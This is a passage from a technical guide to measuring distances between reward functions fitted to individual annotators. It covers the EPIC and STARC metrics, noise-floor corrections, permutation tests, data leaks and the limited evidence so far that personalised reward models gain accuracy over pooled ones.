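Gleave and colleagues designed their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), for agents that take many steps, such as robots. In these tasks, adding a constant is only one of the changes that leave the best behaviour the same. Another is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count.

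EPIC has three steps:

1. Remove the shaping. Replace the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, Z, S′) − R(s, Z, S′) − γR(S, Z, S′)], where Z is a random action, S and S′ are independent random states, and E is the average over them. Any Φ cancels out.
2. Normalise. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen set of transitions, which removes any difference in scale.
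3. Measure. Convert the correlation to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for functions that differ only in scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

When each prompt gets one response and the conversation then ends, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. There are no future rewards, so every term containing γ disappears, leaving the reward for the response minus the average reward for that prompt. EPIC therefore reduces to the correlation of scores described above, converted to a distance. The distance is 0 between A and B and √(0.4/2) = 0.447 between A and C. The distance between A and C falls to 0.10 if warmth varies only a fifth as much.

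The square root is useful for clustering annotators or comparing distances along a chain of them. Without it, 1 − ρ can violate the triangle inequality, making a detour through a third function shorter than the direct route. For three functions at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the two 45° steps are 0.29 each, but the direct distance is 1.

In a simulated maze, EPIC predicted how well agents would do after training. Two learned reward functions at distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one produced agents that scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced agents that scored −27 and −31. These functions kept the same ranking by distance when Gleave and colleagues changed how they sampled the maze.

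They also built a function, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it offered a larger reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when they sampled random movements, which rarely reached the spot, but training on it produced a score of −30. When they mixed random and expert movements, the distance rose to 0.40. The same problem could arise with a chatbot if the comparison left out a style of response that one annotator's reward function scores very highly.

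Sampling too widely causes a different error. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned functions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Because EPIC draws states independently, it could pair the middle of a conversation about tax with a reply about gardening. In the single-response case, the analyst can avoid this by averaging only over plausible responses to each prompt.

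### STARC

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). They use the same three steps but allow several choices at each:

1. Remove what can't affect behaviour. One method, Value-Adjusted Levelling, replaces the reward with the average over possible next states S′ of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′). V(s) is the total future reward to expect from state s under some fixed way of acting. Besides shaping, this removes differences in how a function divides reward among the possible outcomes of one action, because only their average matters.
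2. Normalise. Divide the adjusted function by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

With one response per prompt, V is the average reward for responses to that prompt and nothing follows the response, so the first step again subtracts each prompt's average. The analyst can then divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which is √5 for A and C and 2√5 for B. A and B both become (0.894, 0.447), and C becomes (0.894, −0.447). The distance is 0 between A and B and 0.894 between A and C. Both are exactly twice the EPIC distances. This factor of two holds if both methods use the same responses throughout and measure size by the standard deviation.

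EPIC and STARC distances can differ in longer conversations, where a response affects what the user asks next. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong function was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the equivalent STARC distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this advantage as marginal. The choice of norm, which is how a method measures size and distance, could matter much more. Replacing EPIC's usual norm with ones based on the largest single value reduced its correlation to 0.052. For conversations with several turns, Value-Adjusted Levelling with an ordinary norm is a sensible default.

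### What the regret bounds guarantee

Regret is the loss from optimising the wrong function, measured by the right one. The bound that Gleave and colleagues prove says that if an agent optimises C's reward instead of A's, A's regret is at most

16K × (size of A's function) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K is a number large enough that the agents never produce any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the sample used to measure the distance. If the sample leaves out a transition that an optimised agent would produce, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

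The bound shows that regret must go to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to predict the loss at ordinary distances. In the example with four sampled responses, K is 4, because picking the best of four makes no response more than four times as likely. A's function has size √5 and γ is zero, so the bound is 16 × 4 × 2.24 × 0.447 = 64. A's actual loss is 2.30 − 1.38 = 0.92.

A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a large loss. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance between reward functions could do so in every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect. STARC distances take the environment into account, which allows Skalse and colleagues to prove both upper and lower bounds on regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst results possible for the person. In a given environment, the largest possible regret lies between two constant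 multiples of the STARC distance, so it is small exactly when the distance is small.

They prove that EPIC lacks this property. The EPIC distance can be above zero for two reward functions that rank all behaviour the same way. Its bound also depends on the size of the reward function, which can be large even when the best and worst achievable results are close together.

The worst-case loss may be much larger than the usual loss. Suppose an assistant can produce any combination of detail and warmth within a fixed distance of the average response. Moving from A's favourite combination to C's lowers A's reward by 20% of the gap between A's best and worst. But two responses that C rates equally can differ by 80% of that gap for A, and an assistant following C's function could give the one A rates lower. The bounds cover this second kind of loss, so the average loss from a realistic procedure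 is worth calculating separately.

### The scale problem

Correlation removes the factor of two between A and B. As with any difference in the size of fitted weights, choices alone can't show whether B cares more than A or just answers less randomly. Asking the same questions again doesn't settle it, because both explanations imply the same rates of repeated answers. On the pair that differs by half a unit of detail, A would give the same answer twice 61% of the time and B 79%.

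In research on consumer choice, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, 2007) studied how much of the variation between people might be in overall scale. They fitted several models to ten sets of hypothetical choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. The usual model let people's weights vary according to a normal distribution. In all ten datasets, models that let people differ in overall scale, either as well as or instead of letting their weights vary in this way, did better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. In three of the datasets, the best model let people differ only in scale.

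Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that these models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions of the weights, so the better fit doesn't show that they separate scale from taste. The ten datasets still suggest that much of the variation in fitted weights could come from a common multiplier, and Euclidean distance would count that variation as a difference in taste.

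Additional data can help. *Linking response quality to survey engagement* (Hess and Stathopoulos, 2013) combines people's choices with measures of how engaged they were in the survey. Answering times or stated strength of preference could be used in the same way when annotators compare AI responses, but this requires an assumption about how those measures relate to randomness in their choices.

Many questions don't require separating differences in scale from differences in taste. According to *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010), ignoring differences in scale may have less effect on estimates such as willingness to pay than ignoring differences in taste. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights, so a common multiplier cancels out, as it does in a correlation.

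### Adding up strength of preference

Scale matters when choosing the response with the highest average reward across people. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses by 2 units, and 40% prefer the second by 4. The average reward favours the second response, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But people choose the first response 54% of the time, as they also would if everyone slightly preferred it.

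*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least two types of people and two responses, no method can reliably learn which response has the higher average reward from data that doesn't record who made each choice.

With annotator IDs, we could see that the second group has larger fitted rewards, but not whether its members care more. They may just answer more consistently. If their feelings are only as strong as everyone else's, the average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, and the first response wins. The underlying problem, as Hess and Train put it, is that "utility has no units." Fitting every annotator with a temperature of 1 makes their rewards look comparable, but they may not be.

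Scaling every person's function to the same size doesn't solve this either, because it gives someone who barely cares the same influence as someone who cares a great deal. That may be a fair rule for making decisions, like one vote per person, but it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. For the same reason, an analyst shouldn't add A's loss in reward units to C's. Each person's loss as a share of their own possible gain is easier to interpret, although averaging those shares still gives everyone equal weight.

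### What to report

- Use the correlation of scores, after subtracting each person's average for each prompt, as the main measure. Calculate it on the same responses for every pair of annotators, and report the range across pairs as well as the average. For clustering, convert it to the Pearson distance.
- Report the share of pairs ordered differently, counted directly. Give a second figure that leaves out pairs that either person finds nearly equal. Don't compare these shares with how often people's recorded answers differ, because inconsistent answers raise that rate.
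- Report how much of the possible gain each person keeps when a system picks the best of, say, four responses using the other person's function.
- Report the standard deviation of each person's scores separately, and describe it as a mixture of strength of feeling and consistency. List people whose standard deviation is close to zero, since the correlation between a nearly flat function and any other is mostly noise.
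- Describe the responses used. Ideally, repeat the calculation on ordinary responses from an assistant and on a deliberately varied set. A large gap between the two results would mean that people disagree about features that the assistant's responses rarely vary.
- Leave out Euclidean distances and angles between weights, or give them only beside the correlation of scores.

The distance between two estimated functions can be well above zero even when the true distance is zero. In a simulated robot task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with an equivalent version of itself, and sampling error alone produced a distance of 0.90. The distance between a function and its exact opposite was 1.71.

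## Subtracting the distance that estimation error creates

Suppose an analyst randomly divides one annotator's hundred comparisons into two halves and fits a reward function to each. The two functions will differ because each half contains different slips and too few comparisons to determine all the weights. Training adds more variation if it starts from random values. For example, an annotator whose true weights on detail and warmth are (2, 1) might get (2.3, 0.6) from one half and (1.7, 1.4) from the other. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, these two fits order 14% of pairs of responses differently.

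Reward functions fitted to two different annotators both contain estimation error, so the raw distance between them mixes that error with any real difference. Suppose the two annotators' fitted scores have a correlation of 0.56. Under the normal approximation, their functions order 31% of pairs differently. But if functions fitted to two halves of one annotator's data have a correlation of 0.70, those functions order 25% of pairs differently even though they come from the same person. We need to compare the 31% with this 25% to judge how much the two annotators really differ.

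### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the distance between two functions fitted to separate halves of the same person's data. An analyst can measure it as follows:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, and use the same division for everyone. All of a person's comparisons on one prompt go into the same half.
2. Fit a function to each half of each person's comparisons, with the same method and the same penalty. Learn any shared features from other people's data, because features learned from both halves would carry the same errors into both fits.
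3. Use every function to score a further set of responses, to prompts in neither half, and subtract each function's average for each prompt.
4. Correlate each person's first-half scores with their second-half scores. This is the within-person correlation.
5. For each pair of people, correlate one person's first-half scores with the other's second-half scores, then do the reverse. The average of the two is the between-person correlation.
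6. Repeat everything with many random divisions and average the results, since a single division may be unusually lucky or unlucky.

Crossing the halves in step 5 makes the two correlations comparable. If two people judged the same prompts, their first-half fits may resemble each other only because both reflect the peculiarities of those prompts. A person's own two fits come from different prompts and lack this source of similarity, so comparing first halves with first halves would make people look too similar.

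If people wrote their own prompts, as in PRISM, the bias can be in the opposite direction. Someone who mostly asks about religion will have religious questions in both halves, so their two fits may agree partly because of the shared topic. The analyst should then compare people who asked about similar topics.

### Correcting the between-person correlation

The correct estimate is that the two people really differ on about 20% of pairs. Subtracting the 25% from the 31% gives only 6%, which is too low because shares of reversed pairs don't add.

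The usual correction treats each fitted score as a true score plus an independent error. The errors make each person's scores vary more, but they don't make two people's scores vary together, so they pull the correlation towards zero. This effect is called attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, give his correction, which in this setting becomes

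true correlation = between-person correlation / √(A's within-person correlation × B's within-person correlation)

With the numbers above, the corrected correlation is 0.56/√(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.80. At that correlation, the two people order 20% of pairs differently, so about a third of the apparent reversals came from estimation error.

Subtraction works for squared distances. The squared Pearson distance is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.22 between the two people and 0.15 within one person, a difference of 0.07. Estimation error makes up 30% of the variance in the fitted scores, so the analyst divides this difference by the remaining 0.70 and gets 0.10, the squared distance for a correlation of 0.80.

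Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, use the same correction to compare how monkeys' brains and neural networks classify images. They multiply the four correlations between one observer's halves and the other's and take the fourth root. This would be a mistake for annotators, who may have opposite tastes. If all four correlations are negative, their product is positive, so two people who disagree would appear to agree, whereas an ordinary average would stay negative.

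The correction also requires both correlations to come from the same amount of data. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that the average of half the recordings contains twice as much noise variance as the average of all of them. Analysts who want the correlation they would get from two full datasets therefore apply the Spearman-Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) writes as

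full-data correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between halves. A value of 0.70 becomes 0.82. If the 0.56 had come from functions fitted to everyone's full data, the true correlation would be 0.56/0.82 = 0.68, and the two people would order 26% of pairs differently, not 20%. The formula assumes that doubling the data halves the error variance, which may not hold for penalised fits. Using half-data fits throughout avoids the problem.

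### When the correction fails

The correction removes noise, but it can't restore differences between people that shrinkage has already removed. Suppose 80% of the variance in each person's true scores comes from preferences that everyone shares and 20% from personal taste, so that the true correlation between two people is 0.80. If a penalty halves everyone's personal part, the variance of that part falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The corrected correlation is then 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05) = 0.94, and the estimated share of pairs ordered differently falls from 20% to 11%.

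A strong penalty also inflates the within-person correlation. Eldagla and colleagues refitted their model on five different train-test splits. The average cosine between fits was 0.8649 for both the population's direction and individuals' directions. The individual directions were stable because they were all close to the population's, and Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the personal parts contained nothing reproducible. A high within-person correlation is therefore evidence of individual taste only if it exceeds the between-person correlation.

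Errors that everyone shares are harder to detect. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, show that positively correlated errors can raise a correlation above its true value. An imperfect set of shared features could cause such errors in every annotator's scores, and in both halves of each person's data. Suppose the true correlation between two people is 0.5 and the shared error has half the variance of their true scores. Even after a correction that removes all the independent error, the estimate is

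(0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

and the estimated share of pairs ordered differently is 27% instead of 33%. Splitting the data again doesn't help, because the same error is in every half.

The correction is unstable when the within-person correlation is low. In the example, if that correlation is 0.70 but the analyst measures 0.65 or 0.75, the corrected value is 0.86 or 0.75 instead of 0.80. If the within-person correlation is 0.20 and the between-person correlation is 0.16, the corrected value should still be 0.80, but the same error of 0.05 gives 1.07 or 0.64.

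Rouder and colleagues show that correcting correlations for noise can give very imprecise estimates in psychology experiments that measure how well people ignore distractions. In 24 such tasks, the noise in a single trial was about eight times as large as the differences between people. When they simulated studies with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. More elaborate statistical models did better but were still imprecise.

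Recruiting more annotators doesn't remove attenuation. Rouder and colleagues point out that a study with many people and few trials gives high confidence in a badly biased estimate. For reward functions, reducing attenuation means collecting more comparisons from each person or fitting fewer features. To estimate the typical distance in a population, the analyst can average the within-person and between-person correlations over everyone before dividing, which is much more stable than correcting each pair of people and averaging the results. A corrected value above 1 usually means that the data are too noisy to give a useful estimate, not that the annotators agree perfectly.

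### Shuffling the annotator labels

Even with a reasonable correction, the gap between agreement of 0.70 within people and 0.56 between them might be due to chance. To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, the analyst randomly shuffles the recorded answers to each comparison among the people who judged it, then refits every function and recalculates the gap. Each shuffled "annotator" is a random mixture of real people, so on average its two halves agree no more than the halves of different annotators. If 3 of 999 shuffles produce a gap of at least 0.14, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.004.

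*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) applies this kind of shuffle to the explanations annotators wrote for their labels. In one dataset, the annotator's identity accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variance in the explanations' measured features, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is the lowest that 5,000 shuffles allow, so none of them can have matched the real figure. The differences between annotators were small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

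The shuffle must reassign answers separately for each comparison. If the analyst swaps people's entire records, the fitted functions stay the same and are only assigned to different people. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, describe the same problem in recommender systems, where a model trained with permuted user identities learns the new assignment and performs as well as before.

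Shuffling answers within comparisons requires several people to have judged each comparison. Shuffling across prompts would break the link between people and topics as well as the link between people and tastes, so a significant result could simply reflect that people judged different material. The test also can't separate taste from a lasting habit, such as picking the longer response when tired.

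### Scoring people with somebody else's function

If fitted functions capture individual tastes, a person's own function should predict their held-out choices better than a randomly chosen other person's function does. This comparison is easier to interpret than a correlation, and it works on any dataset with annotator IDs. The advantage was about 40 percentage points for the synthetic people that Eldagla and colleagues built with opposing tastes, and about zero for real annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment, a result the next section examines.

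A positive result is harder to interpret, because another person's function also comes from different topics. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this matters for a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories, helped by a compressed version of six earlier articles linked to the user. They replaced those articles with other people's:

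| Replacement for the user's own history | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 points |
| The most similar available user's history | 3.6 points |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | 0.9 points |

Most of the loss from a random replacement therefore came from the change in subject matter. A wrong history also reduced accuracy more than having no history did. A model trained without history was only 2.3 points less accurate than the one using the right history, so the history contributed far less than the 10.1 points.

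The remaining advantage over a similar user's history was also larger for people in the training data (3.2 points) than for new people (0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2). For reward functions, an analyst can reduce both problems by choosing replacements who judged the same prompts and learning shared features from people who aren't in the test.

A personal function can predict its owner much better than a well-matched stranger's function does and still not be useful. Zheng and colleagues studied video recommenders that give each user their own weights for pictures, sound and text. In one such model, swapping these weights between equally active users lowered accuracy by 4.64 points. Yet the model was 0.69 points less accurate than one that used the same three weights for everybody. The rest of the model had adapted to each user's weights, so swapping them did damage even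 though they had never improved accuracy. When the researchers separated the weights from the rest of the model, the effect of swapping almost disappeared.

An analyst should therefore report the accuracy of three models on the same held-out comparisons: the person's own reward function, a matched stranger's, and the pooled model. Higher accuracy than the stranger's function shows that the two functions differ in a way that affects predictions, while the comparison with the pooled model shows whether using the person's own function improves them.

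### Planting a known difference

When an analysis finds no individual differences, people may be alike, or the method may be too weak to detect their differences. One way to tell is to add a difference of known size to real data and see whether the same analysis recovers it.

Eldagla and colleagues did this in the simulation on PRISM's embeddings mentioned earlier. They chose a direction in embedding space and divided the annotators into two groups with opposite preferences along it. For each comparison, they removed the existing difference between the chosen and rejected responses in that direction and added their own, half as long as the typical difference between two embeddings. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted signal to 0.83 with it. People's own functions predicted 88% of choices, and a single shared function predicted 57%. The method matched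 99% of people to the right group, compared with 56% without the signal.

This shows that 15 comparisons can be enough to find a strong, simple difference, so sparse data alone doesn't explain every null result on PRISM. But it leaves several other explanations open:

- The planted signal was very strong. If embedding differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference along any one of them would be 1/64 of the total length, and the planted one would be 32 times as large. Real embeddings aren't spread so evenly, but the signal would still be unusually strong along most directions.
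- Eldagla and colleagues tried only one other strength, which was eight times larger. Their results don't show how weak a difference the method could detect.
- There were two groups with exactly opposite tastes. Real people may differ in many small ways, and fifteen comparisons might not be enough to learn them.
- They planted the difference in the embeddings themselves, so the features were certain to contain it. If someone cares about a quality that the embedding barely represents, no planted signal of this kind will reveal the problem.

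The method can also predict people's choices accurately without identifying each person's tastes. On the fully synthetic data, where everyone had their own mixture of preferences, it predicted choices well but matched only about half of the people to their own true direction.

Planting signals of several strengths is more informative. Zheng and colleagues tried four and checked how well the fitted weights identified the preference they had given each user. On one dataset, their measure of success rose from 0.57 for the weakest signal to 0.89 for the strongest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that they found no benefit in their real data because individual preferences were absent. I think this goes too far, because their method did little better than guessing on the weakest planted preference and could have missed a real one that was weaker still.

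For reward functions, it would be better to plant differences in the answers than in the embeddings. The analyst keeps the real prompts, responses and number of comparisons per person, and simulates answers from reward functions with correlations of, say, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The simulated people should contradict themselves as often as real annotators do. Running the whole analysis on these answers shows which correlations it can distinguish from 1 and how much shrinkage biases the corrected values.

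### Changing the seed and the base model

Some of the distance between two fits can come from stopping training too early. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the same data from ten random starting points. After 1,500 training steps, the average cosine between the resulting population directions was 0.82, and the lowest was 0.68. After 10,000 steps the average was 0.9999, so the runs were converging to one solution rather than several. Accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 68.1%, so it was almost no help in detecting the problem.

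Agreement between seeds can't replace the split-half comparison, because every run uses the same answers and agreement only shows that the computation is stable. Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same result. When Romanova and colleagues repeated one training run with the same seed, accuracy changed from 74.5% to 73.5% because of small differences in the arithmetic. A one-point advantage for a separately trained personal model could easily come from such differences.

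The pretrained language model that supplies the embeddings is a more serious source of error. In the comparison of ten open reward models described earlier, Christian and colleagues found that one developer's model built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top as the greatest thing ever, while the same developer's model built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first. Across all ten, the base model helped explain which models ranked words alike, but its contribution was small once the researchers accounted for each model's position on a public leaderboard. Because the ten models differ in several ways at once, we can't determine the cause from this comparison.

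Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect of the base model by training reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In tests with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. Models built on Qwen, a third base, still differed from both with that much data. These measurements use one-word answers, so the effect on ordinary responses may be larger or smaller.

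A hundred comparisons from one person won't remove a base model's bias if 77,000 don't. Fitting one annotator's reward model on Llama and another's on Gemma could therefore make two people with the same tastes look different. Using the same base model for everyone prevents this, but it may introduce a shared error that makes people look more alike and that splitting each person's data can't reveal. Fitting new weights on frozen embeddings avoids inheriting the old scoring layer, but the embeddings still determine which qualities are easy to learn from a few choices. The analyst should repeat the whole measurement with a second base model. If the corrected distances change a lot, they depend too much on the embeddings to describe the people.

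### Leaks that make the results look better

A leak gives a model information about the right answer that it wouldn't have in real use. The code released with LoRe, the low-rank method described earlier, contained a clear example. Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe consistently predicted preferences more accurately than the methods they compared it with. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code, they found that it stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected text therefore reached the embedding model surrounded by brackets and quotation marks, and a model could predict every choice by picking the response without them.

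Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly the accuracy of the pretrained reward model without personal weights. They also removed 151 turns where the code had substituted an empty pair of brackets for a missing rejected response. A separate fault was that the code used part of an internal layer in place of the pretrained reward model's scoring layer, which affected the comparison with that model. They report that the discrepancy was attributed to the formatting fault in correspondence with LoRe's researchers. Neither fault is in LoRe's mathematics, but the original accuracies are no longer good evidence for it.

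The leak would also have invalidated any measurement of the distance between annotators. Every annotator appeared to prefer text without brackets, and all the basis functions converged on that preference. The functions fitted to two different people would have been nearly identical, and so would those fitted to two halves of one person's data. A split-half test would have shown almost no noise and excellent agreement between people.

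The accuracy itself should have raised suspicion, because a model can predict 98% of someone's choices only if that person would repeat about 96% of them, far above the 60 to 80% typical of contested comparisons. Another safeguard is to replace every choice with a coin flip and refit, which should give accuracy near 50%. Eldagla and colleagues did this on their corrected data and got 50.6% and 49.8%. The coin flips have to come before any formatting. In the faulty code, the response that won the flip would then still have been the one without brackets, so accuracy would have stayed high and exposed the leak. If the flips come after formatting, the brackets no longer predict the choice and the leak goes undetected. It also helps to read a few dozen comparisons exactly as the embedding model receives them.

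Splitting the data by pair instead of by prompt causes a subtler leak. In Community Alignment, an annotator picks the best of four responses, which gives three pairs with the same winner. If two of those pairs are in the training data and the third is in the test data, the model can predict the third by memorising the winning response, without learning anything that applies to other prompts. Eldagla and colleagues note that this favours trained models over untrained baselines, which have memorised nothing.

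Splitting by pair also makes the noise floor too low. If the annotator clicked the wrong response, the error affects all three pairs, and the split can put it in both halves. The two fits then agree partly because they share that error, so the within-person correlation is too high and the correction removes too little of the distance between people. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same half prevents this. In conversations with several turns, later prompts contain the earlier text, so it is safer to keep the whole conversation in one half.

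## How much individual difference has been found so far

Reward functions fitted to individual real annotators have rarely predicted more than one extra choice in a hundred correctly compared with a similar pooled model. Gains are much larger for simulated people. They are also larger for one recent method, but it was compared with a different kind of pooled model.

That method, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to read three of a person's past choices, describe the person's tastes, write a weighted list of criteria and score two responses against that list. The table compares its results with those of four methods described earlier.

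| Study and data | People | Comparisons per person | Baseline | Personalisation gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 real | Median 225 | Same model without personal parts | −0.1 |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment, new people | 60 real | 5 to 50 | Same model without personal parts | −1.2 to −0.3 |
| Eldagla and colleagues, PRISM | 1,029 real | Median 15 held out | Another person's function | About 0 |
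| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | 1,287 real | About 3 conversations | Pooled, same data | +0.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 40 real | 50 to 150 | Pooled, same data | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM, Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM | Real in the first two, simulated in the third | Varies | Pooled | Positive on all three |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 720 real | 3 | Pooled, different kind of model | +2.1 |
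| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 131 real | 3 | Pooled, different kind of model | +5.5 |
| Barreto and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 500 simulated | 10 | Pooled, same data | +7.9 |

### No gain on Community Alignment or PRISM

Eldagla and colleagues took the English part of Community Alignment, kept people with at least 50 usable pairs, and sampled 200 of them. The median person had 225 pairs, probably from only about 75 separate choices, since picking the best of four responses produces three pairs. They held out 20% of the conversation turns for validation and 20% for testing.

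The personalised model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3.0 points more than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs, so the whole gain came from the shared direction. An analyst who compared the full model only with the pretrained one would have wrongly credited personalisation with a 3-point gain.

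There was no gain among people with more data either, including the 141 with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250. Removing the penalty on personal deviations changed their contribution only to −0.12 points. However, training stopped when validation results levelled off, which can keep the deviations small even without a penalty.

They also ran LoRe on the same corrected data. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of held-out ones, 3.2 points below the pretrained model. With a single basis function, which gives everyone the same ranking, it almost matched the pretrained model. The additional functions mostly helped it memorise the training choices.

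On PRISM, a person's own function predicted their held-out choices no better than another person's did. The shared direction predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model. In a run of the planted-preference test with no planted signal, personal functions predicted 54.2% of choices and a single global function predicted 57.3%. The fit in that run was weaker than the main one, but it also showed no sign of a benefit from personal functions.

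Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover. They used embeddings from one 8-billion-parameter reward model and assumed rewards were linear in those embeddings, so they could have missed preferences that are weak or that the embeddings represent nonlinearly. Using only English data probably also removed some of the cultural variation that Community Alignment's designers worked to include.

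### Large gains for simulated people

Barreto and colleagues' baseline was fair because they fine-tuned the pooled and personalised models from the same pretrained network, using choices by the same 60 simulated raters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses. They built their pipeline separately from LoRe's.

The large gain reflects how the people were simulated. Each simulated person liked each of the 13 text properties with probability 0.7, so two of them have opposite tastes on 42% of the properties on average. Real annotators may disagree on far fewer.

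The contrast with real people is clearest when a model has to adapt to a new person. For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model's shared parts to 140 people, then estimated personal deviations for 60 others. The table shows how much adaptation changed accuracy compared with using no personal information.

| Comparisons from the new person | Real people, Community Alignment | Simulated people, UltraFeedback |
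|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.2 points | −3.7 points |
| 10 | −1.1 points | +7.9 points |
| 25 (real) or 30 (simulated) | −0.3 points | +14.0 points |
| 50 | −0.5 points | +15.1 points |

Perfectly consistent simulated people needed more than five comparisons, and ten were enough, but real people showed no gain even with fifty. Eldagla and colleagues say that the difference for real people disappears as comparisons accumulate, but it was slightly larger at 50 than at 25, though with only three runs that increase could be chance. The population part alone predicted 66.6% of the choices of people outside the training data, 2.9 points more than the pretrained model, so the shared preferences did carry over to them.

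In a more realistic simulation, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, a dataset that reward models had already scored. Each model was trained on many people's choices, so the models tended to agree, and the researchers kept only the comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons from a model left out of training, their method matched or beat the pooled one in most cases.

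They conjecture that the advantage would be greater with the real people behind those reward models, because averaging has removed some of the differences between people. The Community Alignment result does not support this. Real people may differ more than averaged models do, but they are also less consistent, and ordinary datasets do not filter out the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees.

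### Small gains on PRISM and Reddit summaries

Cai and colleagues give the best evidence of a small gain on real people. They used PRISM and Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which annotators compare two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained on half the people, adapted to the other half, and repeated this with 20 different splits. Their pooled model used the same training data and, as far as their description shows, the same embeddings.

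On PRISM, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. On the Reddit summaries, it rose from 67.8% to 68.8% with 100 training comparisons per person, and from 68.1% to 69.3% with 150. The paper's headline figures are higher, at 65.3% for PRISM and up to 69.7% for the summaries, but they use embeddings from a newer reward model. Without any personalisation, that model was 0.8 points better on PRISM and 1.8 points better on the summaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal weights.

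Most of the other personalised methods tested did no better than the pooled model on PRISM. GPO reached 64.2%, VPL 64.3%, LoRe 63.0% and PAL 61.5%. On the summaries, LoRe beat the pooled model, but only by about half a point.

Even the half-point gain on PRISM may not come from personal weights. Cai and colleagues don't report a test in which everyone keeps the shared starting weights, so the gain could come from better shared features. Several details point that way:

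- Dropping the extra emphasis on hard-to-predict people lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and this emphasis changes the shared features as well as the starting weights.
- Moving from one base function to two gave only a slight improvement. With one function, personal weights can't change how responses rank unless they change sign.
- In training on PRISM, each person's weights moved by a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, which may leave them very close to the starting point.

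But accuracy for new people rose as they supplied more comparisons. Shared features alone wouldn't cause that, so the method probably learned something about individuals.

The selection of datasets follows LoRe's, but the results show no sign of LoRe's formatting error, which made almost all of the annotators' choices predictable. The pretrained reward model scored 59.5% on PRISM here, close to the 59.0% that Eldagla and colleagues found on correctly formatted data.

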